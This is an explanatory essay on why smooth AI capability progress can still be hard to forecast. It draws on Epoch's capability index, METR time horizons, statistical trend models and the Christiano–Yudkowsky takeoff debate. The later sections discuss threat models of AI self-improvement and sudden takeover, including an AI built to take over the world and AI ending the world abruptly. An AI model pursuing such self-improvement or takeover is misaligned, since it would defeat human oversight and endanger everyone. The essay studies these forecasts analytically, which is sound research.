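# Smooth and Predictable Progress in AI: How Capability Growth Can Be One Without the Other

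## What it means for progress to be smooth or predictable

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is the growth over time in what AI systems can do. Researchers track it by giving successive systems the same benchmarks, or standard tests, and plotting the scores against release dates. Some of the resulting curves climb smoothly and others jump, and some are much easier to forecast than others. A smooth curve can still be hard to forecast, because it can change speed without jumping. Someone who knows that AI capability will rise without jumps may therefore be unable to say even roughly where it will be in three years. Writers on AI often assume that smooth progress is predictable. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, writes in its online textbook that in a "continuous" takeoff capabilities follow "smooth, predictable trends", and it offers continuity as a measure of surprise.

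Progress is smooth, as the term is used here, if a measure of it has no sudden jumps that are large relative to the measure's usual pace. Progress is more predictable the smaller the errors people make when forecasting the measure from information available beforehand. The rate of progress is the slope of the measure over time, for example in index points or doublings per year. The lead time is how far ahead a forecast is made.

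A jump is a sudden gain worth many years of progress at the previous rate. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a survey of historical technologies, calls such a gain a discontinuity and records those worth more than ten years. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the arithmetic. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago, had been rising by 2 units a year, and now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, but five years have passed, so the jump is worth 95 years.

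A trend break is a lasting change in the rate of progress, with or without a jump. The airspeed record had both a jump and a trend break. In 1956 a British research aircraft, the Fairey Delta 2, beat the record by a margin that AI Impacts equates to 19 years of progress at the earlier rate, and the record's average growth rose from 16 to 129 miles per hour per year. A trend break without a jump is hard to see at the time. AI Impacts generally waits for the third data point before treating faster growth as a new trend.

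### Four combinations

The balance of a savings account with a fixed interest rate grows smoothly and predictably. It increases exponentially, by the same percentage each month, and anyone can calculate what it will be in three years.

Progress can be smooth but hard to predict if its rate changes over time. The research group Epoch AI rates AI models on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and tracks the frontier, which is the best score any released model has reached by a given date. It estimates the rate of progress at 6 points a year for conventional language models and 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering). Over three years, the lower rate adds 18 points and the higher rate adds 42. A change in slope alone can therefore put a three-year forecast off by 24 points,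 which is more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's leading model of June 2024, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released fourteen months later.

Progress can also be jumpy but predictable, like a staircase with scheduled steps. The computing capacity of the world's largest data centre grows this way, because the record stands until someone finishes a bigger one, and outsiders can watch it being built. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a collection of the group's posts, no site will meaningfully exceed SpaceX's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and new sites should then bring the record back to its trend by early 2028. Whether such a step counts as a jump depends partly on how it is measured. AI Impacts subtracts the years spent waiting, so a century's worth of progress in one day would not count as a jump if it followed a century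 without progress.

Progress that comes in unforeseen leaps is neither smooth nor predictable. In 1987, a new ceramic raised the highest known superconducting temperature by the equivalent of 140 years of progress at the previous rate, according to AI Impacts. Extrapolating the earlier record would not have predicted this jump.

*Continuous takeoff is a bad name*, an essay on the vocabulary of this debate, makes the same separation using mathematical functions. An S-shaped curve is continuous but hard to extrapolate from data on only one side of its bend. Rounding to the nearest integer gives a discontinuous function that is easy to extrapolate from a few points. The essay addresses a long-running argument between two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano, who expects steady progress, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who leaves more room for big, unforeseen insights. According to the essay, they disagree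 about how much future progress will resemble past progress, and the word "continuous" obscures this.

One reason people conflate smoothness with predictability is that the two go together in a simple model of progress. The essay suggests picturing progress as insights that arrive at random, rare and large in Yudkowsky's view, frequent and small in Christiano's. If the insights arrive independently and at a fixed average frequency, progress is both smoother and more predictable when they are small and frequent. The typical error in the total is about 10% when a hundred insights are expected in a period, and about 50% when four are expected. But this calculation assumes that the average frequency is fixed and known, whereas it drifts in the models where smooth curves become hard to forecast.

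### The Epoch Capabilities Index and the time horizon

Two measures of AI capability have run long enough to show a trend across several generations of models. Most benchmarks have not, because they tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. At that point the best models all score near 100%, so the scores no longer show which is better.

The ECI gets round this by stitching benchmarks together, 41 of them in Epoch AI's current overview. Models that have taken several tests make it possible to compare the tests' difficulty, much as examiners can compare two papers that some of the same students sat. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the method, which borrows from the statistics of educational testing. In the version that Epoch AI describes, each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score is

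expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

This is a logistic curve, shaped like a stretched S. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, using only the benchmark scores and not release dates or computing power. Since November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, it has used a Bayesian model, which gives a range of plausible values for each number. Epoch AI sets the scale by defining Claude 3.5 Sonnet's capability as 130 and GPT-5's as 150.

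One ECI point therefore has no meaning on its own, and how much it changes a benchmark score depends on the benchmark. Epoch AI gives ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, a slope of 0.08. Near the middle of the curve, one more point of capability adds about five percentage points on ARC-AGI and two on WeirdML. Epoch AI intends equal distances on the index to be equally impressive, and reports that when the index launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. A model's ECI score can also change when new data are added. OpenAI's o3 scored about 144 in one version of the index and 147 in a later one, a difference equal to more than two months of progress at the recent speed.

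The time horizon comes from METR, an organisation that tests how well AI systems carry out long tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in the working time of a human expert, that a model completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled people to do most of them against the clock and estimates the length of the rest. Each model then attempts each task several times. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the curve that it fits to the results, which in plain form is

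chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the task's length, h the model's 50% time horizon and b a number for how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

When h doubles, the chance that a model with b equal to 1 succeeds on a task at the old horizon rises from 50% to 67%. METR (2026) warns that this does not mean the model can work alone for twice as long or automate twice as much of anybody's job. A two-hour horizon also does not mean an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The error bars on horizon estimates have usually spanned a factor of two in each direction. METR considered any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with the task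 suite it was using in May 2026.

### How the choice of measure changes the answer

Suppose a model's underlying ability rises by exactly 14 ECI points every year, and someone tests each year's model on a benchmark with the difficulty and slope of ARC-AGI. The formula gives these scores:

| Year | Ability (ECI) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 121 | 0.6% |
| 1 | 135 | 10% |
| 2 | 149 | 68% |
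| 3 | 163 | 98% |

Ability grows at a constant rate, but the score hardly moves in the first year, gains 58 percentage points in the second, and then levels off near 100%. It takes eighteen months to go from 10% to 90%. By AI Impacts' method, the second year contains six years of progress at the first year's rate. On a benchmark with WeirdML's shallower slope, the same rise would take almost four years and would not stand out.

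Real scores follow this pattern too, though ability seldom grows so steadily. On a mock version of a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad, Epoch AI reports scores of 1% for GPT-4 (March 2023), 7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 87% for GPT-5 (August 2025). The index rose by about 4 points between the first two models and 20 between the last two. Capability therefore grew nearly five times as fast in the second period, but the exam score grew thirteen times as fast because scores on this test don't rise in proportion to ability.

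The index may not show progress more accurately than the score does. *General capability*, an essay on the units of such scales, explains that the modelling assumptions fix the size of the intervals, as they do with IQ. A trend that is straight on the ECI, which uses a logistic formula, could curve under another formula that ranked the models in the same order.

The time horizon can also look smooth or abrupt depending on the scale. A horizon that doubles every few months looks flat for years and then rises steeply on a linear scale, but it is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same height. The scale also changes the size of forecasting errors. A forecast that is one doubling too low is off by one hour if the true horizon is two hours, and by sixteen hours if it is thirty-two. The number of jumps a researcher finds depends on which curve they treat as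 normal. AI Impacts found eleven jumps in the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships when it assumed linear or exponential growth, and none when it fitted a hyperbola, a curve whose growth rate keeps rising.

How smooth progress looks also depends on how often it is measured. A plot of every release in Epoch AI's data shows that the ECI frontier barely moved for almost a year after GPT-4, and that OpenAI's o1-mini raised it by 6.6 points on 12 September 2024, more than a year's progress at the older rate. The year-end values for 2023, 2024 and 2025 are 126, 143 and 155, which show two fairly similar annual gains but neither the standstill nor the jump. AI Impacts had only one figure for European book production every fifty or a hundred years, far too few to distinguish a sudden jump from decades of faster growth.

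The choice of tasks can change the measured rate of progress. After METR enlarged its test suite from 170 tasks to 228, its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reported that the estimated doubling time since 2023 had fallen from 165 days to 131, for mostly the same models. Over three years, those two rates produce horizons that differ by more than a factor of three. The way the curve is fitted can also affect the result. METR took the results of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model with a horizon of about 12 hours, and changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success. The horizon fell to 9 hours even though the record had improved, because the fitted curve no longer had to be flatter to account for failures on easy tasks. Differences of that size hardly affect a trend that covers several orders of magnitude, but they can make a single release look like a leap or a disappointment.

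Lead time affects predictability but not smoothness. The change from 6 to 14 points a year makes a three-year forecast wrong by 24 points but a three-month forecast wrong by only 2, which is within the uncertainty of most models' scores. Published error bands can hide how much the error grows with lead time. Epoch AI's 90% band for the next frontier model is 8 points wide in June 2026, where its fitted data end, and only 10 points wide at the start of 2027. It widens so little because the calculation includes scatter around the trend and uncertainty about its slope, but assumes that the straight line will continue without a break.

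### Warning and dates

Smooth progress helps someone planning for powerful AI mainly by giving warning. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes Christiano's account of continuous progress, in which the world will have very powerful AI before it has incredibly powerful AI. People would then meet weaker versions of a danger first and could test their defences on them. Christiano thinks the gap will probably last years, but the essay points out that his definition doesn't require this. The length of the warning depends on the rate of progress, which can be fast or slow even when progress is smooth.

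The warning can also be hard to interpret. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses nuclear fission as an example. The number of new neutrons that each neutron produces can vary continuously, but the chain reaction dies out if that number is below one and grows if it is above one. An engineer who watched the number rise smoothly would still need to know the threshold to predict when the reaction would start to grow.

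Frequent measurement can reveal a change in the pace of progress soon after it happens. In simulations with synthetic data, Epoch AI could reliably detect a twofold acceleration within two to three months. That helps a developer that tests every new model and ties its safeguards to the results. But a government that needs three years to pass a law and train inspectors has to begin before the tests show anything, so it needs a forecast of when they will.

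## Statistical models in which a smooth curve is hard to forecast

How quickly forecast errors grow with lead time depends on whether and how surprises last. An unexpectedly good test result may be a fluke that disappears at the next test, or a real gain that lasts but doesn't affect later progress. It may also be the start of faster progress, in which case the old forecast gets worse every year. Statisticians have a standard model for each case.

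The models in this section all use the same example, an index that gains 14 points a year, the recent speed of the ECI, while random disturbances push it off course. The sizes of the disturbances are invented for illustration. The forecaster knows the model and the current rate of progress, so errors come only from later disturbances. "Typical error" means the standard deviation. About two-thirds of errors are smaller than that if they follow a bell curve. The models allow the index to fall, although a real frontier cannot.

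### Passing noise, lasting shocks and a wandering rate

In the fixed-trend model, the index scatters around a straight line:

y(t) = y(0) + 14t + e(t).

Here t is the time in years and e(t) is a new disturbance at each reading, typically 1.5 points in size. A system may score high because the benchmarks happened to suit it, but the next reading still scatters around the same line. A forecaster who extends the line typically misses by 1.5 points, whether the forecast is for one year ahead or five. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, call such shocks transitory because they do not accumulate.

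They do accumulate in the random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + 14 + n(t).

Each year the index rises by 14 points plus a random shock n(t), whose typical size K is 3 points, and the next year starts from the new level. A lucky discovery worth 3 extra points leaves the index permanently 3 points higher but doesn't speed up later progress. Because the shocks are independent, they partly cancel out, and their variances (the squares of their typical sizes) add up, not the sizes themselves. After h years the variance is K²h and the typical error is K√h, or 3.0 points at one year, 5.2 at three and 6.7 at five. Since K√h is in points and h is in years, K is in points per root-year.

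In the wandering-rate model, the shocks hit the rate of progress r(t) instead of the index:

dy/dt = r(t), where r(t) starts at 14 and follows a random walk.

The rate drifts by q = 4 points a year per root-year. It has typically changed by 4 points a year after one year and by 9 after five years, so by then it will probably be between 5 and 23 points a year. Statisticians call this an integrated random walk, because the index is the sum, or integral, of a rate that follows a random walk. *Fitting State-space Model for Long-term Prediction of the Log-likelihood* (Kitagawa, 2022) gives a version with discrete time steps, in which each period's gain equals the previous period's gain plus a shock.

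A shock to the rate does more damage the longer it has to act. If the rate rises from 14 to 18 points a year just after someone makes a forecast, the index will be 4 points above the forecast after one year, 12 after three and 20 after five. More generally, a shock that arrives s years into the forecast period has h − s years left to act, so it moves the final level by its own size times h − s. Squaring these contributions and adding them up over the whole period gives the variance:

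variance = q² ∫₀ʰ (h − s)² ds = q²h³/3.

The typical error therefore grows as h to the power 3/2. When q is 4, the typical error is 2.3 points at one year, 12 at three years and 26 at five years.

| Model | Typical deviation of one month's gain from the current rate | Error at 1 year | Error at 3 years | Error at 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trend | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Random walk with drift | 0.9 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 6.7 |
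| Wandering rate | 0.06 | 2.3 | 12 | 26 |

The wandering-rate curve is by far the smoothest from month to month. The index should gain 1.2 points in an average month, but it falls in about three months out of ten under the fixed-trend model and in about one out of eleven under the random walk. Under the wandering-rate model, it falls only if the rate has drifted below zero. *Gaussian process priors with Markov properties for effective reproduction number inference* (2025) gives the mathematical reason.

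That paper models the spread of an epidemic. It uses an integrated random walk to encourage smooth estimates, because such a path has a definite slope at every moment, whereas an ordinary random walk never has one.

The wandering-rate curve is also easier to forecast than the random walk for lead times of up to about sixteen months, but at five years its typical error is almost four times the random walk's. The expected five-year gain is 70 points, and about two-thirds of wandering-rate paths gain between 44 and 96. Errors of that size build up even though no single month looks like a jump.

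### Several disturbances at once

A real measure can have all three kinds of disturbance. The usual model for this is the local linear trend, which *State Space Modelling for detecting and characterising Gravitational Waves afterglows* (2024) applies to fading light from astronomical events. In plain form it has three equations:

reading = level + passing noise

next level = level + rate + lasting shock

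next rate = rate + shock to the rate.

Each of the simpler models is this one with some of the disturbances set to zero. If the disturbances are independent, the variance of the forecast error at horizon h is σ² + K²h + q²h³/3, where σ is the size of the passing noise and the last term comes from shocks to the rate. With the values from the example, the typical error at one year is 4.1 points, and shocks to the rate account for about a third of the variance. At five years the typical error is 27 points, and those shocks account for 93% of the variance. A good record at one year is weak evidence about five-year forecasts, because different disturbances dominate the errors at the two horizons.

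The model settings that forecast best one month ahead can forecast poorly over longer periods. Kitagawa fitted a wandering-rate trend with a seasonal component to a monthly food series from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The settings that best forecast the next month had a typical error of about 12 units one month ahead and 87 units fifteen months ahead. Settings chosen for twelve-month forecasts had a slightly larger error at one month (16 units) but a much smaller one at fifteen months (36 units). They also produced a smoother trend. The short-term settings probably did worse at fifteen months because they let the slope move freely, so the model treated passing fluctuations as lasting changes in slope and extrapolated them.

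The wandering-rate model can also do worse than a plain random walk. Kitagawa fitted both models to 486 days of Tokyo temperatures. When fitted for one-day forecasts, both had typical errors of about 3 degrees one day ahead. Twenty days ahead, the wandering-rate model's typical error was 5.9 degrees and the random walk's was 4.6, even though the random walk's estimated trend was wigglier. Most of the difference disappeared when Kitagawa tuned the wandering-rate model for long-range forecasts. A model that extrapolates the latest slope is a poor choice for temperatures because they do not keep rising at the pace of a warm week.

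Double exponential smoothing, a forecasting rule many businesses use, rests on the same assumption. It keeps a running estimate of the level and slope of a series and gives recent data more weight. According to *Forecasting Process Details*, part of the documentation for SAS's statistics software, the rule is equivalent to a model whose slope changes at random. Under the documentation's formula for forecast errors, with a smoothing weight of 0.5, the typical error is three times as large five periods ahead as one period ahead, and fifteen times as large twenty periods ahead.

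### The cost of estimating the rate

So far we have assumed that the forecaster knows the current rate of progress. In practice, forecasters estimate it from past data, which adds another source of error.

For the random walk with drift, the natural estimate is the average of the last m yearly gains. Its variance is K²/m. An error in the rate is multiplied by h over h years, so it adds K²h²/m to the variance of the forecast. Farmer and Lafond add this to the variance from future shocks:

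variance = K²(h + h²/m).

With five years of data, the typical errors in the example rise from 3.0, 5.2 and 6.7 points to 3.3, 6.6 and 9.5. With two years of data, they rise to 3.7, 8.2 and 12.5. Uncertainty about the rate and future shocks contribute equally to the error when the forecast covers as many years as the data. In longer forecasts, uncertainty about the rate contributes more.

Measuring more often does not improve the estimate of a random walk's drift. The average yearly gain is the last reading minus the first, divided by the number of years, so the readings in between cancel out. Two years of weekly tests therefore give no better estimate of the drift than one test at each end. Under the fixed-trend model, every reading helps because the noise in each is independent. Five yearly readings are enough to keep the typical five-year error to 3.7 points.

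The forecaster also has to estimate K, the size of the shocks, and a short record may make them look too small. If the drift and K are both known, a 95% range for the five-year forecast extends 13 points either side of the central value. If the forecaster estimates both from five yearly gains, and happens to get K right, the range has to extend 26 points either side to be equally reliable.

Under the wandering-rate model, a longer record can make the forecast worse, since old data reflect a rate that no longer applies. Even a perfect estimate of today's rate doesn't help much at long lead times, because the error at five years is still 26 points with one.

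Models in which progress has some momentum fall between the random walk and the wandering-rate model. Farmer and Lafond consider one in which part of each year's shock carries over into the next year. With the carry-over of 0.63 that best fits their data on technology costs, the typical five-year error in the example rises from 6.7 to 8.8 points, even though yearly gains vary by the same amount. If the drift is known, the error at long lead times still grows roughly as the square root of h. It grows faster only if changes of speed last much longer. Farmer and Lafond note in a footnote that a varying drift can easily make squared errors grow faster than the square of the lead time. In the wandering-rate model, squared errors grow as the cube of the lead time.

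### Switching between two speeds

The rate of progress may also change rarely and abruptly instead of drifting. In *Pitfalls and Opportunities*, a survey for macroeconomists, Campbell and Perron (1991) describe a model by James Hamilton in which the trend growth rate switches at random between a low and a high value. Suppose, for example, that the ECI switches between its two estimated speeds, 6 and 14 points a year, at random every four years on average in either direction, that it is now in the fast state, and that there is no other noise.

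A forecast of 14 points a year will be exactly right if no switch occurs, which has a 78% chance over one year, 47% over three and 29% over five. If a switch does occur, the forecast can be too high by up to 8 points over one year, 24 over three and 40 over five. The typical errors over these periods, counting exact forecasts as zero, are 2.1, 9.3 and 18 points.

These figures are close to those of the wandering-rate model at one year because a change of 8 points a year every four years adds as much variance to the rate, per year, as a continuous drift with q equal to 4. They are lower at five years because the switching rate is always one of two values, while the wandering rate can drift without limit. Over several decades the fast and slow periods average out, so the errors of a forecaster who assumes 10 points a year grow only as the square root of h.

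The switching model can also give forecasters false confidence, because several perfect one-year forecasts in a row are quite likely and do not make a switch any less likely the following year. Under the random walk, forecasts miss from the start, and the early misses show roughly how large later ones will be.

Campbell and Perron also discuss a simpler approach, proposed earlier by Perron, that allows a single change of slope in the whole record. This can describe a past trend break well. But it treats the break as a one-off event, so it doesn't provide the estimate a forecaster needs of how often breaks happen.

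### Jumps on a schedule

The index in the example could also rise in scheduled steps. Suppose it stays flat for three years, then gains 42 points in a day, on a date everyone knows, and repeats this pattern indefinitely. Its average rate is still 14 points a year. Forecasters with the schedule make no errors, but someone who knows only the average trend and draws a straight line through the middle of the steps will typically miss by 12 points and sometimes by 21.

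If the same 42-point steps arrive at random, once every three years on average, the typical forecast error is 24 points at one year and 54 at five. A chart of past scores might look much the same as it would if the steps came on a known schedule, but the errors differ because the forecaster no longer knows when the next step is due.

Random steps have lasting effects, so the forecast errors they cause grow as the square root of the lead time h, as in the random walk with drift. The size of individual jumps matters most at short lead times, because many shocks average out over a long period. When Farmer and Lafond simulated random walks with more frequent extreme shocks, forecast errors rose mainly at short lead times.

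Other information can replace the schedule. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) examines forecasts of a technology's cost based on how much of it manufacturers have produced. If production speeds up, the forecast cost falls faster, so a forecaster may be able to anticipate the change in speed. But the error formula assumes that future production is known. A forecaster who also has to predict production has the same problem with production as they originally had with cost.

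### Why short records rarely show which model is true

Economists have long tried to find out from data whether shocks last. Consider the gap between an index and its trend line, and suppose that a fraction φ of it remains after each period:

gap(t) = φ × gap(t − 1) + shock(t).

Each shock is gone by the next reading if φ is 0, as in the fixed-trend model, and lasts forever if φ is 1, as in the random walk with drift. Statisticians call the second case a unit root. A standard unit-root test assumes that φ is 1 and rejects that assumption only if the data fit it badly.

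Campbell and Perron ran two unit root tests on simulated series of 100 readings, with 5,000 series for each value of φ. When φ was 0.90, half of every shock disappeared within seven periods, yet the tests rejected a unit root in only 25% to 29% of the series. When φ was 0.98, they rejected it in 6% to 10%, hardly more often than when φ was 1. The tests also made the opposite error. In series with a small lasting component and a lot of temporary noise, they rejected a true unit root at least 98% of the time.

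A hundred annual readings would take a century to collect. Four years of quarterly scores on an AI index give sixteen readings, and weekly testing would not help much, because the question is whether a shock still affects the scores years later.

*A critique of the application of unit root tests* (Cochrane, 1991) shows that better tests cannot remove the problem. For any series with only temporary noise, there is a nearly identical one that also contains a random walk, with shocks too small to detect in a given finite sample. In the example, a random walk with K equal to 0.3 would raise the fixed-trend model's five-year error only from 1.5 to 1.6 points, but the lasting shocks would eventually dominate. A test can separate the two kinds of series only by ruling out such borderline cases in advance.

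The same difficulty applies to the rate of progress, where it does more harm. If the rate in the random walk with K equal to 3 drifts slightly, with q equal to 1, the drift typically moves the index by 1.6 points over two years. Ordinary shocks move it by 4.2 points over the same period, so the drift would be very hard to notice. Over ten years, the drift moves the index by 18 points and the shocks by 9.5. A model could therefore pass every test on a two-year record and still omit the main source of error at ten years.

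Breaks in the trend make the tests even less reliable. Campos, Ericsson and Hendry note in *Cointegration Tests in the Presence of Structural Breaks* that a series with only temporary noise can appear to have a unit root if its trend has changed. An analyst may then conclude that every shock is permanent, when only the one change in trend was.

Choosing the wrong model does not always make forecasts worse. In Campbell and Perron's simulations with φ at 0.98, shocks faded, but a model that treated them as permanent still gave better forecasts twenty periods ahead than a model with a fixed trend, with a mean squared error of 21.6 compared with 28.0. But those forecasts extended only a fifth as far ahead as the data went back. A three-year forecast from three years of AI scores depends much more on the choice of model.

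A more direct check is to make hindcasts at several lead times and see how fast the errors grow. If the rate of progress is known, the typical error at three years should be the same as at one year under the fixed-trend model, 1.7 times as large under the random walk with drift, and 5.2 times as large under the wandering-rate model. Farmer and Lafond take this approach because most of their series are too short for unit-root tests. They pool many technologies to get enough forecasts, but AI has no such pool of independent histories. The period from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to December 2026 is long enough for only one three-year forecast without overlap.

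Theory alone cannot settle which model describes AI, or how large q is if the rate wanders, and observing a single change of speed helps little. If changes arrive at random and a four-year record contains exactly one, the 95% confidence interval for the average time between changes runs from under nine months to more than 150 years.

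## Arguments for and against trusting a trend in AI

A few years of test scores cannot show whether the rate of AI progress is stable, so arguments for and against trusting the trend are mostly about what causes progress. The most common argument for trusting it is that thousands of researchers and engineers each make small improvements, so their good and bad luck averages out and the total rises steadily. This averaging explains why the curve has few jumps, but it makes the curve predictable only if the contributors' luck is mostly independent.

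### Averaging and shared shocks

Suppose N teams contribute equally to progress, and what each adds in a year typically varies by σ. Let ρ be the correlation between any two teams' results, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. The variance of the average contribution is then

variance = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N).

Averaging over more teams reduces the variation specific to each team but not the variation they share. With 100 independent teams, the standard deviation of their average contribution is 10% of a single team's. If the correlation between any two teams' contributions is 0.2, the figure is 46%, and even a million teams would only reduce it to 45%.

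Suppose that the 100 teams together add 14 points a year to an index, and that each team's yearly contribution typically varies by as much as its average. The total yearly gain then varies by 1.4 points if the teams are independent and by 6.4 points if the correlation between them, ρ, is 0.2. If the shared part of the variation lasts for three years, as a change in funding might, a three-year forecast typically misses by 19 points. It typically misses by only 2.4 points if the teams are independent and their luck changes every year. The two curves could still look equally smooth from month to month, because averaging across teams removes individual jumps and a shared change of 6 points a year shifts any one month's gain by only half a point.

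AI developers buy similar chips, depend on the same investors, read the same papers and build on the same basic designs, so a chip shortage would slow them all, and a better training method would soon speed them all up.

The contributions have to be small as well as numerous. If one of a hundred independent contributions carries half the total weight, the total still varies about half as much, in proportion, as a single contribution does. This makes AI's smooth progress a little puzzling. An airliner has thousands of parts that engineers improve in parallel, but language models have a fairly uniform design and owe a lot to a few well-known ideas, each of which might have produced a spike. Perhaps the many parts are mostly outside the model, in the chips, the data, the settings of each training run and the software that spreads the work over thousands of machines.

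Another explanation is that researchers make a field's biggest discoveries early, because there are many ways to find them, and later make mostly small ones. Progress should then become smoother as the field matures, until a new approach leads to another series of big discoveries. Progress may instead depend on researchers' knowledge, which grows steadily even when a bottleneck delays visible results. This explanation is hard to test, and it predicts a constant rate of progress only if the number of researchers and the help they get from AI stay constant. Smooth progress in many unrelated fields might also have a common cause that nobody has identified, in which case nobody can tell when it will stop operating.

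### Christiano's case for steady progress

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued about these questions in a long online chat. They started from Christiano's 2018 essay on "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from being useful to transforming the world. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. It now doubles about every 25 years, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander's 2022 summary of the debate. Annual growth would therefore rise from about 3% to 19% on its way to 100%. Growth would pass through intermediate rates in this scenario, but anyone who extrapolated the 3% would be badly wrong.

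Christiano expects gradual progress mainly because of competition. He thinks big, sudden gains are easy only where few people have looked for them. Once a technology attracts a lot of money, developers quickly find the easy improvements. If someone can raise a given sum to build an AI that could take over the world, someone else could almost certainly have profited by spending half as much on a weaker version six months earlier. He expected AI developers and chipmakers to be spending trillions of dollars by then, which would leave little room for anyone to leap ahead.

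Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample was AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Christiano replied that this happens when a large laboratory enters a field in which individual programmers had held the record. In a follow-up conversation, he estimated how far DeepMind's Go programs were ahead of the old trend. An improved version was about 3,200 points stronger than the best program of 2012 on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, so DeepMind had made 16 years of progress in five. After allowing for extra hardware and flaws in the ratings, Christiano settled on a lead of about ten years, close to the threshold above which AI Impacts records a discontinuity.

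Christiano attributed the jump in Go to a jump in spending. Progress per dollar may have been steady, but a forecaster in 2014 would have had to foresee DeepMind's budget. Christiano accepted this, saying that a forecast would depend on exactly how progress responds to research spending. Forecasts based on experience curves have the same weakness, because they require an estimate of future production. Christiano also said that his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if spending on AI research went from $100 billion in total to $1 trillion in a single year.

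Christiano distinguishes smoothness from predictability most clearly when he describes AI taking over AI research. He expects "a somewhat rapid change in derivative", meaning a change in the rate of progress, once AI contributes more than humans do. He imagines AI research doubling in speed after 12 months, then after another 6, and then after another 3. By month 21 it would be eight times as fast, while a forecaster who assumed a doubling every 12 months would expect it to be only 3.4 times as fast. If the intervals kept halving, the speed would double infinitely many times within 24 months. Real limits would stop this first, but until then the curve would have no jumps.

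Elsewhere he does not separate smooth progress from predictable progress. He says that because AI becomes continuously more useful, he can reason about what it will be like before and after it speeds up research. He also argues that when AI first matches human output in some field, it will be improving at about today's rate, unless research and development (R&D) is growing much faster by then. That conclusion depends on the condition about R&D, because continuity alone would allow any rate of improvement.

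### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky's first objection is that a smooth cause can have an abrupt effect, as in a nuclear chain reaction near its threshold. He compares a reaction in which each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average with one in which it produces 1.001. After 10,000 generations, the first has shrunk to less than 1/20,000 of its original size, and the second has grown to about 22,000 times its original size. He expects something similar when AI systems become able to improve themselves.

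Christiano's best reply is to measure self-improvement directly, by how long an AI would take to improve itself to a vastly higher level without help. He argues that if one system could do it in a day, a system built years earlier could have done it in a month, and so would have got there first. He guessed that the time needed might halve every year, which would bring it from a month to a day in about five years. Yudkowsky doubts that any such curve exists below the threshold at which a system can sustain its own improvement. A system below that threshold might never reach the higher level, however long it ran, just as a chain reaction that is dying out never grows.

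Yudkowsky also argues that a predictable measure may be the wrong one to watch. He expected world output to stay on trend until AI brought the world to an abrupt end. World output is the sum of many activities, and many of these depend on slow institutions. He says scientists can already design a vaccine in a day and the rest of the time goes to approval, so an AI that designed one in an hour would make little difference. The summary of the debate gives the example of an imaginary AI whose effective IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, researchers report slightly better results on some benchmark, and in the year it goes from 66 to 200, it transforms society. The growth rate is the same in both years, but people may not discover the right measure until afterwards.

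Yudkowsky is clear that a smooth or predictable measure can hide a surprise. But he blurs the distinction between smooth and predictable progress when he argues that AlphaGo, the language model GPT-3 and the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold 2 refute smooth progress because they surprised people. A surprise may come from a jump or from steady progress that few people were measuring.

His main example from biology is the difference between chimpanzees and humans. According to the summary, the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees and again between chimpanzees and humans, but only the second step led to mathematics and spaceships. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so they may have been a few simple changes away from being much better at both. AI developers, he argues, do select for usefulness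 and would look for such changes early. The summary gives the comparison little weight because of this argument.

Yudkowsky's more practical objection is to Christiano's choice of precedents. He agrees that progress can come from many small, well-funded improvements, but says this is typical of a few industries, such as chipmaking. He argues that new technologies often start in small, neglected parts of large fields. The Wright brothers, for example, accounted for a tiny share of the world's spending on transport. Christiano replies that if this were the usual pattern, prototypes in ordinary fields would regularly go straight from worthless to very valuable, and he sees few that do. Readers can check this part of the dispute against the history of technology.

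### Bets on smoothness and bets on speed

Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to find something to bet on. Christiano guessed that yearly income from Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing computer code, would quickly reach a starting level below $10 million and then double every year. Yudkowsky suggested that Christiano should win if the income followed a smooth exponential and lose if it looked jumpier. They never settled the terms, but such a bet would have tested only smoothness. Income that tripled every year would grow just as smoothly as income that doubled, but from the same starting level it would be 7.6 times as high after five years.

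Christiano also predicted that competition would erode the large markup on Nvidia's AI chips. He admitted, however, that he had lost a similar bet the year before, when his other chip stocks rose 50% and Nvidia rose 70%. Even if competition eventually wears down a lead, this argument can't be used to predict how soon.

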